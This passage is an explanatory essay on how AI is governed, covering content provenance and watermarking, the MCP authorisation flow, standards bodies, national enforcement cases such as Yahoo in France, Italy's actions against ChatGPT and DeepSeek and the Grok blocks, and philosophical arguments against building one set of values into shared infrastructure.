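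C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other media came from, relies on certificates. It also relies on defaults if image generators automatically attach its signed records, called manifests. A website could go further and refuse uploads without a manifest. But anyone can remove a manifest by taking a screenshot, and a missing manifest doesn't show whether a picture is real or fake, because most pictures have never had one.

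A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content itself. In one common design for text, the AI system uses a secret key to sort the possible next words into a "green" half and a "red" half, and sorts them again for every new word. It then leans slightly towards green words. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green words and calculate how far the count exceeds chance:

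score = (green words − half of all words) ÷ (½ × √all words)

Suppose a text of 200 words has 130 green ones. Chance would give about 100, so the score is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. If the words are independent, ordinary text would score that high less than once in 50,000 tries. A text of 20 words with the same share of green ones would score only 1.3, which happens by chance about one time in ten, so the method works poorly on short messages. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal. A shared standard would make the key harder to protect, because each additional organisation that can check for the watermark could leak the key to someone who wants to remove the watermark.

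The EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, which gives marking techniques some legal backing. A provider can build the marking into its hosted service, but users of an open-weight model can often switch it off.

Limits on crawling are much simpler. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages, including for AI training. Since the 1990s, website owners have used a text file called robots.txt to list which crawlers should stay away from which pages, and the IETF published a formal specification for it in 2022. A newspaper can name an AI company's crawler in the file and ask it to keep out of the whole site. The file doesn't block access, so the crawler can still collect the pages.

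European law gives such requests more weight. EU copyright rules let owners use a machine-readable notice to reserve their rights against commercial data mining, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. In other countries, the same notice can be only a request.

### Following one agent's request

Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks an AI assistant to find every customer in a certain district and summarise their claims. The customer files sit behind an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification, which took effect in July, describes what happens if the server requires authorisation:

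1. The assistant's software, called the client, requests the files. The server refuses because the request has no access token, a piece of data that proves permission. The refusal includes directions to the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and can list the permissions the client will need, such as reading files.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server, preferably by giving a web address where a description of the software is kept.
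3. The employee's browser opens a page where the employee approves the access.
4. The client receives a token for this particular MCP server. It attaches the token to every request from then on.
5. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and was issued for its own use. It must reject tokens meant for any other server.
6. If the client later tries to change a file, the server refuses again and states which further permission is missing. The client can ask for a new token that includes it.

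This is a refusal to connect that includes instructions for getting in. Most of this mechanism comes from OAuth, the established standard that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six changes in the July version and emphasises that none introduces a new concept. One requires the client to check which authorisation server sent a reply whenever the reply includes that information. Such checks matter more for agents because one client may deal with many servers in different organisations.

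The familiar design makes adoption easier, but the rules are optional, and a developer can offer an MCP server without any authorisation. The authorisation rules contain many requirements marked "MUST", but these apply only to developers who choose to support authorisation. Mohiuddin overstates the problem in a draft submitted to the IETF, which doesn't represent the IETF's position, by claiming that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements at all.

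The token shows what the employee allowed but little about who is asking. The client's description identifies the software, but not the particular agent, its model or the company responsible for it. Proposed agent identifiers would fill this gap. In one approach under discussion at the IETF, an agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. A website can then check the signature, admit agents from known operators and refuse anonymous ones. If an agent misbehaves, the website's owner knows whom to complain to, provided the operator published the key under its real identity.

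Logging is the least settled of the three stages. The July revision deprecated MCP's built-in logging feature, though it will work for at least another year, according to Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*. Companies can add their own controls. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification describes a checkpoint between agents and tools that verifies identities, keeps audit records and refuses a request whenever one of its own components fails.

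Even then, no single record is complete. The authorisation server may record that the employee approved access, and the MCP server may record the search for customers in the district. Only the company that runs the assistant is likely to have the employee's original instruction. An investigator who wanted all three records might have to approach three companies in three countries.

### The standards now in progress

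In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US government's standards agency, launched an initiative on AI agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. So far, NIST has produced a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission, and a request for comments on agent security. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the identity project may lead to a demonstration of how companies could apply existing standards to agents. NIST's frameworks aren't binding, but Pillsbury notes that they often influence what regulators expect and what buyers demand in contracts.

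| Body | Work on AI | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Agent identity, authorisation and security | Concept paper published; comments closed in April 2026 |
| IETF | Machine-readable preferences on AI use of web content; signed requests from bots | Working groups set up in 2025 to draft specifications |
| ITU | Standards specifically for AI agents | Development has started |
| ISO, with its partner body IEC | General AI standards, including one for managing AI within an organisation | Management standard published in 2023; no standards focused on agents yet |
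| CEN and CENELEC | Harmonised standards for the EU AI Act | Missed the original deadline of April 2025; first draft went out for public comment that October |

The formal bodies are moving more slowly than the companies. MCP reached its fifth version in July 2026, less than two years after its release, while CEN and CENELEC took more than two years from the Commission's request to the first public draft. That draft covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work and keeps records, rather than how a system behaves in a particular exchange. Suppliers get a presumption of compliance only once the Commission publishes the reference to the finished standard. For now, the protocols that spread fastest have little legal backing.

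### Form and purpose

Critics object that a protocol specifies the form of an exchange and seldom its purpose. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* shows a typical request to a tool, which contains the protocol version, the name of the tool, the search term ("otters") and the name of the client software, but not the reason for the search. The insurance employee's search would look just as innocent whether the company used the results to help customers after a flood or to raise prices in a district where most people belong to a religious minority.

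Supporters can fairly reply that some rules don't depend on knowing an agent's purpose. A rule that agents must identify themselves governs the form of an exchange, so it fits naturally in a protocol. Permissions can also limit harm regardless of purpose. An agent with read-only access to customer files can't delete them, whether its user is malicious or careless. But permissions don't help with the insurance search, because the harmful use needs the same permission as the helpful one.

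Protocols can also require users' consent, but a consent screen has limits. The Model Context Protocol's general principles call for users to understand every operation they approve, and leave developers to design screens that make this possible. Even with a clear screen, an employee might understand a search and approve it for a bad reason.

A standard could also add a field for the purpose of each request, or a label that rates the content. In 2000, Lessig described rating systems for pornography and hate speech. Such a label can travel across every border, but it runs into the same disagreements as a rule against insulting religion. A dishonest user can enter a false purpose, such as "flood relief".

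The declaration might still be useful. Customs officers can't open every parcel, so they rely on forms that state the contents, and a false statement is itself an offence. A signed and logged declaration could similarly give investigators evidence of a lie, even though the protocol couldn't detect it when the agent sent it. This would deter people only if a government with authority over the user were willing to investigate and punish false declarations.

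## The case that governments, not technical design, do the enforcing

Some legal scholars think that nearly every rule on the internet depends on a government willing to punish offenders, whatever the engineers intended.

The American law professors Goldsmith and Wu made the best-known version of this argument in *Who Controls the Internet* (2006). In the 1990s, many people expected the internet to escape national law, since a website could operate from one country and break the laws of many others. The book recounts how governments regained control. Like Lessig, Goldsmith and Wu accept that software constrains what people can do, but they argue that the people who write and run it live in countries whose governments can fine or arrest them.

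A government often can't reach a foreign publisher, but it can usually reach someone the publisher depends on, such as an internet provider, a search engine, a bank or the publisher's own sales office. Movius (2007), reviewing Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu's *Who Controls the Internet*, describes coercion of these local intermediaries as the core of the book. For example, many online casinos operated from Caribbean islands where American prosecutors had no power, but their customers paid with American credit cards. In 2002, New York's attorney general got Citibank to refuse the payments.

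Control of this kind can be useful without being complete. Laws against burglary make it riskier and rarer, even though burglaries still happen. Goldsmith and Wu consider government coercion the biggest omission from most forecasts about globalisation, as Salons reports in *Who Controls the Internet*, a review of their book. Other scholars thought they had overcorrected, including Mueller (2006), who accused them in *The New Cyber-Conservatism* of "premature triumphalism" about the territorial state.

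The argument applies to chips and protocols too. ASML needs export licences from the Dutch government, which can punish the company for shipping a machine without one. On this view, a technical chokepoint is an intermediary with few rivals, and it enforces a rule only because some government can coerce it.

### Yahoo in Paris

The book's main example is a lawsuit from 2000. Two French groups, the League Against Racism and Antisemitism and the French Union of Jewish Students, sued Yahoo because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. French criminal law forbids displaying such objects. In May a Paris judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France.

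Yahoo replied that its servers and most of its customers were in the United States, that the First Amendment would prevent an American court from enforcing the order, and that the company had no technical means of complying. Gomez asked three experts about the last point: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces their findings.

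A website can see the numerical address of each visitor, and internet providers receive those addresses in blocks. The experts therefore asked how many French users had an address that led back to a French provider. The association of French providers told them that 20.57% of its members' connections used addresses that didn't look French, which left 79.43% that did. A survey showed that 87% of people who connected from home used one of those members. Multiplying the two shares gives a cautious estimate, because it counts every customer of the other providers as unidentifiable:

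0.7943 × 0.87 ≈ 0.69

The experts put the figure at about 70%. Many of the users they missed were with multinational providers such as AOL, whose French customers appeared to be in Virginia. Others hid behind "anonymizer" sites, which replaced the visitor's address with their own.

Laurie and Wallon suggested asking visitors with an ambiguous address to declare their nationality. They estimated that this would raise the success rate from 70% to nearly 90%, so the question would have to identify about two-thirds of the remaining users. Cerf doubted this, pointing out that users could lie, that many considered such questions an invasion of privacy, and that people outside France might wonder why a French court order obliged them to answer. But he accepted the 70% figure at the hearing.

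Gomez noticed that Yahoo already showed French visitors advertisements in French, so it could evidently tell where many of them were. Yahoo would also learn the delivery address when a French buyer bought something. It already refused to sell human organs, drugs, cigarettes and live animals, so adding Nazi objects to the list would cost it very little. On 20 November he gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for each day of delay.

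In January 2001, Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions, for Americans as well as the French. It denied that the French court had forced it to do so. Goldsmith and Wu are sceptical, since Yahoo had a French subsidiary whose income a French court could seize. Yahoo also sued in the United States. Rulings published by the digital-rights group EFF show that a district court refused in November 2001 to uphold the French order against speech that was legal in America. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2004 because American courts lacked jurisdiction over the French groups. No American court ever enforced the order, but Yahoo had already banned the items.

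### How far a removal order can reach

Yahoo's ban went further than the French court required because it affected customers everywhere. Judges in later cases had to decide whether a government could demand a worldwide effect.

European law lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them, such as a link to an old article about a debt they have since paid. According to 5RB's *Google v CNIL*, the French privacy regulator, CNIL, required Google to delete these links from every version of its search engine, but Google deleted them only from its European versions. In September 2019 the EU's highest court largely agreed with Google. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019) requires a search engine to remove the links from its versions for all EU countries and to discourage people in the EU from finding them through foreign versions, but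 it doesn't require worldwide removal. The judgment still lets national authorities order worldwide removal under their own law after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

Nine days later, the same court decided a case brought by Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician whom a Facebook user had called a "corrupt oaf". Austrian judges considered the post defamatory. The EU court held that EU law doesn't prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove such a post worldwide, along with identical or equivalent posts, as long as the order respects international law.

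A court's formal authority can therefore extend well beyond its country's borders, provided the company has something to lose within them. Facebook had to take the Austrian courts seriously because its European business was based in Ireland. A small foreign website without staff or income in Europe could have ignored the same order. Other governments can also imitate worldwide orders. If Austria can delete a post for readers in Brazil, a government that punishes blasphemy can try to delete one for readers in Austria. Location-based blocking avoids much of this conflict, and a hosted AI service can use it as easily as a search engine can, since it also receives its users' IP addresses.

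### How a national filter works

If a foreign company refuses to comply, a government can turn to the networks on its own territory. China has the most elaborate system. Its internet traffic enters and leaves the country through a small number of gateways run by state-owned carriers, so the government can inspect it there. When someone in China tries to open a forbidden website, the filter has several chances to stop them:

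1. The user's computer asks the domain name system for the site's numerical address. The filter recognises the name and sends back a false address before the real one arrives.
2. If the computer already knows the right address, the carrier can discard everything sent to it.
3. Many innocent sites may share that address. In that case the filter reads the name of the site, which most encrypted connections still reveal in their opening message, and sends forged signals that make both ends hang up.
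4. The user may hide the name by using a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel to a server abroad. The filter looks for traffic that resembles a VPN, and can contact the suspected server to see whether it answers like one.

Many democracies stop at the first step and ask internet providers to return false addresses. Users can often get around this by changing one setting on their computer.

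The Chinese government also pressures companies. Websites need a licence to operate in China, so they delete much forbidden material themselves. Foreign companies with Chinese customers are vulnerable to this pressure too. In 2017 Apple, which makes and sells phones in China, removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese app store at the government's request.

A determined user can still find a VPN that works, so the filter relies on most people not bothering. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone didn't lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information, and nearly half never used it. But when Chen and Yang temporarily encouraged some of them to read foreign news, many kept reading it afterwards. The filter was effective partly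 because the students hadn't realized that the blocked news was worth reading.

National filtering therefore works best against conduct that matters because millions of people take part in it. A government that wants most citizens to use approved chatbots can succeed even if a few percent use a VPN. Filtering works poorly when one person can do the damage, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack has a much stronger reason to get past the filter than someone who wants help with homework.

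### Italy, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy was the first Western country to suspend ChatGPT. Its privacy regulator, the Garante, opened a case against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. The Garante objected that OpenAI hadn't clearly told users how it collected their data and had no adequate legal basis for training models on it, as TuttoTech's *Il Tribunale di Roma ha annullato la multa* (2026) explains. OpenAI risked a large fine if it ignored the order, so it cut off Italian users itself. ChatGPT came back about a month later with more detailed privacy notices and some protections for minors. OpenAI hadn't retrained its models, and TuttoTech calls the changes partial compliance.

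The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025. The court annulled it a year later, and Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judges never considered whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. Under EU rules, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian order, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's European establishment in February 2024. The court held that the case should have moved to Ireland at that point. The subsidiary gave European regulators a local company they could act against, but it also meant that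 Italy lost authority over the case.

A company without such an establishment can face every national regulator separately. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. The regulator complained, among other things, that the company had been late to appoint a representative in the EU, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

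DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was harder to pressure. When the Garante questioned it in January 2025, the company replied that it had not entered the Italian market, that EU privacy law didn't apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) confirms the app's removal but records that Italians could still reach the chatbot through its website. The regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order could make the service less convenient for Italians, but it couldn't remove copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models already on people's computers.

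Italy's consumer authority, the AGCM, made more progress with smaller demands. In April 2025 it opened its own investigation over the risk of hallucination, in which chatbots state falsehoods as fact. This time DeepSeek negotiated, promising to show warnings in Italian and, as GALA reports, to translate its terms and conditions. The company had to report on its progress within 120 days and risked a fine of up to €10 million if it didn't make the changes, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). By the end of April 2026, the AGCM (2026) had announced that permanent warnings now appeared below the chat window. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations, but the authority acknowledged that current technology can't prevent them entirely. Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI told The Star that the interface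 changes were fairly easy, while the technical improvements were "harder to guarantee".

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women and children into sexual images. Indonesia restricted access to Grok on 10 January. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said this was to protect "women, children and the larger community", as Fortune (2026) reported.

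Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator had sent formal notices to xAI and to X, Musk's social network, asking for technical safeguards. The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026) reports that the regulator found X's replies insufficient because they relied mainly on users to report bad images after the fact. Both countries could impose a block without the companies' cooperation because they have authority over their local internet providers.

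Malaysia unblocked Grok on 23 January, two days after officials met representatives of X. The communications minister said that users could no longer edit images to produce obscene material and that X had confirmed this, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia lifts ban on Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X promised in writing to improve the service and obey local law. Indonesian officials said they would test the company's claims and block Grok again if they found violations, according to The Independent's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision*.

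Both governments got what they asked for within three weeks, but the blocks may not have been the main reason. Regulators from Europe to Asia were condemning Grok at the same time. Mint's *Grok deepfake controversy* reports that, as the backlash grew, X first limited image tools to paying customers and then restricted edits showing people in revealing clothing. The written promise to Indonesia is better evidence that a block can work, because X made it to get access to that market.

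### The European Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require its provider to reduce serious risks. If that fails, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or order the provider to withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, 40 times what the Garante tried to collect from OpenAI.

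Most foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU for the Commission to deal with, but the main threat to a provider is losing access to a market of about 450 million people. The powers are too new for anyone to know how companies will respond, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can also use older law. On 31 August it placed ChatGPT under the stricter duties of the Digital Services Act, which apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Adnkronos' *ChatGPT, Reddit e Roblox nel mirino dell'antitrust UE* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to adapt. Because the threshold is based on users in the EU, a company can't avoid the duties by keeping its staff and servers outside Europe.

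### When a company can afford to refuse

A company with only its profits in mind would obey a foreign government when

cost of complying < profit from that market + fines and assets the government can collect

Yahoo faced a daily fine, had income in France and could comply by extending a list of banned goods. DeepSeek could write warnings in Italian cheaply. If Italy had demanded that DeepSeek eliminate hallucinations, no threat could have made it comply, because nobody knows how to eliminate them.

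A small market has less power to enforce its rules because a company gives up little revenue by leaving. If a new safeguard costs €50 million to develop and a country brings in €5 million a year, the company may prefer to leave. Even a fairly large, rich country can face this response. In August 2023, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers as a new law required.

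A large population isn't enough either. Indonesia has roughly 280 million people, but it blocked Reddit for 11 years before the company met its requirements and the government restored access in July 2026 (Antara News, *Indonesia lifts 11-year Reddit ban after regulatory compliance*, 2026). Reddit presumably earned most of its money elsewhere and could afford to wait. Governments may also want something from the companies they regulate. *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) describes American technology companies pressing Indonesia over its planned AI rules while the government was trying to attract investment in AI talent and infrastructure.

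Small countries can respond by acting together. The Philippines also blocked Grok in January, so for a few days X faced restrictions in three countries with a combined population of more than 400 million. Business Today's *Indonesia restores access to Elon Musk's Grok under 'conditional' approval* (2026) calls this a "policy domino effect" and says it forced xAI to comply. But the three governments were responding to the same scandal, and each lifted its block on its own terms. A company can split such a group by offering one member a better deal.

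EU laws such as the AI Act apply in every member state, so a company can't escape them by moving from Italy to Spain. In 2006, Goldsmith and Wu described how the EU's privacy rules had become global standards because many companies found it simpler to follow them everywhere than to run separate systems.

Pooling also concentrates responsibility. When Ireland became the lead regulator for OpenAI, the other national authorities handed over their files, and only Italy continued its own investigation. According to the trade publication PPC Land, this is a structural weakness because a company can influence which regulator it faces by choosing where to open its office. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by having the Commission enforce the rules. Member states still have to agree on those rules first, and agreeing on technical documentation was easier than agreeing on blasphemy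 would be.

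## The case against building one set of values into shared infrastructure

Some philosophers and critics of the technology industry want to keep contested moral views out of shared infrastructure, even if building them in would work. They worry more about who has the right to enforce a rule than about who is able to enforce it, which is what supporters of chip controls, protocols and territorial law mainly disagree about.

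Their argument has three steps:

1. A chokepoint applies one rule to everyone who depends on it.
2. Reasonable people disagree about many rules.
3. Whoever controls the chokepoint therefore imposes an answer on people who had no say in it.

Suppose the maintainers of an agent protocol required every agent to refuse requests to insult a religion. A satirist in Paris, where blasphemy is legal, would be bound by the same rule as a believer in Jakarta, where it is a crime. If the maintainers instead forbade such refusals, the believer would have to use a protocol whose agents insult religions on request. Neither could vote the maintainers out, and leaving the protocol would cut them off from everyone who stayed.

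A protocol usually has one specification for the whole world, but a hosted service can often detect a user's country and apply different rules there. The argument against building in one set of values therefore applies to a hosted service only if the company running it chooses one rule for all users, as Yahoo did when it banned Nazi items worldwide.

### Choosing principles without moral agreement

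*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes the philosophical case against trying to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Iason Gabriel works at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and writes about alignment, the task of making AI systems act in line with human values. He thinks no current theory is likely to contain the whole truth about morality. Even someone who discovered that truth couldn't convince everyone else with evidence and reasoning alone, because people hold different beliefs about how to live, many of them reasonable. The American philosopher John Rawls called this "the fact of reasonable pluralism".

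Building a single moral doctrine into AI would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel warns that with a powerful technology, this could become a form of domination. The objection would stand even if the doctrine were correct, because they would still live under rules they had no part in choosing.

Gabriel looks instead for principles that people can accept for different reasons. Rawls called this kind of agreement an "overlapping consensus". Human rights are Gabriel's main example. One person supports them because human life is sacred, another because they are part of a contract between citizens and the state, and a third because they tend to make people better off. All three can agree that the police shouldn't beat prisoners without settling their disagreement about morality.

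He also points out that people once accepted serious injustices as normal, and that we may be doing the same. This is a good reason to be careful about infrastructure in particular, because it changes slowly. Websites were slow to adopt encryption even though hardly anyone objected to it on moral grounds. A mistaken moral rule with loyal defenders could take even longer to remove.

### Decolonial and Ubuntu criticism

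*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) draws on colonial history to argue that a supposedly universal ethics is often just the ethics of a dominant group, applied to everyone else. It uses the term "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. It also distinguishes "metropoles", the centres of power, from "peripheries", which have less power and often dispute the centre's authority. Governments used to be the main metropoles, but technology companies can now fill that role. The paper examines whom AI standards protect and who gets to set them.

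Hate speech detectors show how shared software can impose one group's values on another without anyone intending it. Researchers found that some detectors flagged the everyday language of Black and queer people as toxic. A platform that used such a detector everywhere would punish people for talking normally among themselves, because the detector reflects other people's idea of what counts as an insult.

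Mohamed and colleagues want people at the periphery to help design AI systems and the rules for them, but they don't conclude that every place should be left to its own rules. They describe how the British firm Cambridge Analytica tested election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection there was weaker than in Britain. Local control would do little for people whose government has no working privacy regulator. Mohamed and colleagues also admit that dividing the world into "the West and the rest" can oversimplify people's lives, and that scholars can end up speaking for the oppressed.

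A more specific criticism comes from Ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa which holds that a person becomes a person through relationships with other people. In a paper described in the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi applies Ubuntu to AI and argues that the harms AI causes, especially through automated decisions, are fundamentally violations of those relationships. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020), Mhlambi wants to replace the belief that rationality makes someone a person.

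The choice of values would change how a protocol handles privacy. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) explains that the usual liberal approach treats privacy as an individual's right to control their own data, and consent as a single transaction that makes collecting it legitimate. This conflicts with Ubuntu and other relational philosophies, which hold that data about one person also affects others. If a woman uploads her genetic test to an AI health service, she also reveals something about her brothers, who never see the consent screen. The authorisation rules in MCP follow the individual model, in which one user approves access on one page. A protocol based on Ubuntu might ask for the family's approval as well. Many people would find that intrusive, including some in Africa, so making it the worldwide standard would also impose one set of values on people who don't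 share them.

In an interview summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi said that a process seeking fairness and consensus will always be slow, and that this is fine. Such a process would be hard to combine with protocols that change as quickly as MCP. Developers who waited for consensus might find that everyone had already adopted something else.

This criticism also has a practical side. Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* points out that many governance models assume a country has mature infrastructure, strong regulators and its own AI industry. A country that lacks these may be unable to apply rules copied from one that has them.

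### The claim of states

Many governments say that they should set the rules for their own public. This is a claim about authority, and a government can make it even if it is too weak to make a foreign company obey. Goldsmith and Wu made a different claim, that governments have the power to enforce rules.

The 2019 G20 summit produced the Osaka Track, a declaration on moving data across borders. Several developing countries, including Indonesia, India and South Africa, wouldn't sign it. Mohamed and colleagues report that the declaration didn't seem to represent these countries' interests and priorities. China's 2019 governance principles for AI call for international cooperation that fully respects each country's own principles and practices.

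Gabriel gives qualified support to the case against a single set of values. An AI system could follow the principles of justice of the society that uses it, if those principles have the right kind of support there. People would then live under rules they had endorsed. Americans already judge some systems this way, for example when they object that software used to recommend whom to parole departs from American ideas of fairness.

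But he doesn't think local principles are enough. Two societies can each have decent principles and still come into conflict because both are sure they are right. AI may also be hard to divide by country. Governments have changed how people use the internet in different places, but its basic protocols have effects everywhere.

### What else a hub can do

Even if everyone behind a chokepoint agreed on a rule, they might hesitate to build the means of enforcing it, because whoever controls the chokepoint could use the same means for something else. Farrell and Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's use of a shared hub to spy on other countries or shut them out.

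SWIFT's founders had no such plan. A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they were afraid of depending on a rival system that belonged to one New York bank. By 2016 it was carrying messages for some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its uses then widened in stages:

- In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator.
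- When the US Treasury demanded the records after September 2001, SWIFT could hardly resist, since it kept a copy of them in Virginia.
- In 2018, six years after the United States and the EU had together made it cut off Iranian banks, SWIFT disconnected important Iranian institutions again under American pressure, although the EU opposed it this time.

Most people would probably support the search for terrorists' money. Far fewer agreed with the 2018 decision, but by then SWIFT had already shown it could disconnect a country's banks.

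The internet shows that a powerful state can refrain from using shared infrastructure to exclude others and still use it to spy. The United States mostly avoided using the internet's hubs to exclude other countries, both because it lacked the institutions to do so and because American leaders thought an open internet was good for democracy and for American companies. But it did use the hubs for surveillance on a huge scale. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, said, "This is a home game for us."

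Chips with expiring licences would give the licensing authority a list of who owned the chips and the power to slow any of them down by refusing a new licence. Governments might agree to this to stop secret training runs, then find the authority withholding licences over a trade dispute. Requiring several parties to approve each refusal would reduce the danger, if they were independent enough to withhold approval.

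### Replies to the argument

One reply is that nobody can keep values out completely. Lessig made this point about the internet, and Gabriel makes a similar one about AI, doubting that engineers can first solve the technical problem of alignment and then load whatever values they like. Many AI systems learn by maximising a numerical reward, which suits moral theories about maximising happiness better than theories about rights that nobody may violate. Even so, some designs leave people more choice than others. A protocol that lets each server choose its own content rules imposes less than one with a built-in list of forbidden topics.

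Another reply is that people can cooperate without agreeing on principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle a particular case while disagreeing about the theory behind it. The philosopher Charles Taylor observed that Buddhism gives individual humans a much less special place in the universe than Western philosophy does, but can support the same human rights. Such an agreement may be fragile if some parties accept it only because it suits them for now. But if each party has its own deep reasons for the rule, the agreement may last longer than one that depends on a single philosophy.

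Some disagreements are also smaller than they look. In its 2017 AI plan, China set itself the goal of becoming "a primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Some English translations changed this to "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, took it to mean that China intended to dominate the industry.

For a few harms, the second step of the argument barely applies. More than 180 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. It would be odd to say that an AI company imposes foreign values by refusing to help someone make one. But states that agree on a ban can still distrust the means of verifying it. The convention has never had an inspection system, and talks on creating one collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

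The most serious reply is that a state may not speak for the culture it governs. A government that jails journalists may say that criticising leaders is foreign to its culture, but the journalists belong to that culture too. Gabriel rejects the idea that whoever governs a territory may decide how people there use AI. He thinks designers may need to build in limits where a practice is oppressive, even if most of the society supports that practice. *Cultural Differences as Excuses* (2020) takes up the same worry but argues that a human-rights approach to governing AI needs cultural values, for both philosophical and practical reasons.

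This reply weakens a government's claim to speak for its people, but it doesn't show that a foreign company or government speaks for them any better. Someone in Jakarta who dislikes Indonesia's blasphemy law may also dislike having an American firm decide the matter.

### A short common list

These arguments point towards a compromise in which shared chokepoints would enforce a few prohibitions that almost everyone accepts, and local rules would cover the rest. For example, a host would refuse to help with biological weapons in every country, but follow local law on blasphemy. The internet offers a partial precedent. Farrell and Newman note that the United States committed itself to keeping online business free of government control, except for truly compelling problems such as child pornography.

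A list of values shared across countries would have to be very short. By 2018, 90 countries had made statements about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but only 28 supported a ban. Gabriel notes that people widely accept duties not to harm others, but that duties to provide things like health care get much less support. A list of duties not to harm would rule out some terrible uses of AI but give little guidance on the rest.

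Agreement on words can also hide disagreement about what they mean. Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents on AI ethics and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what these principles meant and how to apply them. Almost every government would agree to ban help for terrorists, but some call peaceful opponents terrorists. Whoever interpreted the ban would have to decide whether to accept that label.

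The compromise doesn't settle who would write the list. Companies produced the largest share of the documents Jobin reviewed, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel considers asking what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. He thinks they would want AI to be safe and under some human control, and might insist that it benefit the world's poorest people. But whoever carries out the thought experiment does know their own beliefs and place in society, and these could influence their conclusions.

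Voting would give people a say, but they would first have to decide whether states or individuals vote. Tuvalu would count as much as India if each state had one vote, while India alone would outvote most of the world's countries combined if each person had one. Even then, a majority may not have a consistent view. Suppose three countries must decide whether AI systems may explain how to make explosives. They can ban it, allow it only for licensed users such as mining engineers, or allow it for everyone. Country C likes licences least because it expects rich countries to get most of them.

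| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Ban | License | Allow |
| Country B | License | Allow | Ban |
| Country C | Allow | Ban | License |

Countries A and C prefer a ban to licences. A and B prefer licences to allowing it for everyone. But B and C prefer allowing it for everyone to a ban, so each option loses to another by two votes to one. The French mathematician Condorcet discovered this problem in the 18th century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can avoid every difficulty of this kind. If the countries vote on two options at a time, the order decides the result, so whoever chairs the meeting could pick the rule by choosing which vote to hold first. Voting first between a ban and licences ends in allowing it for everyone, while voting first between licences and allowing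 it ends in a ban.

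## Do chip controls hold against smuggling, rented computing and substitutes?

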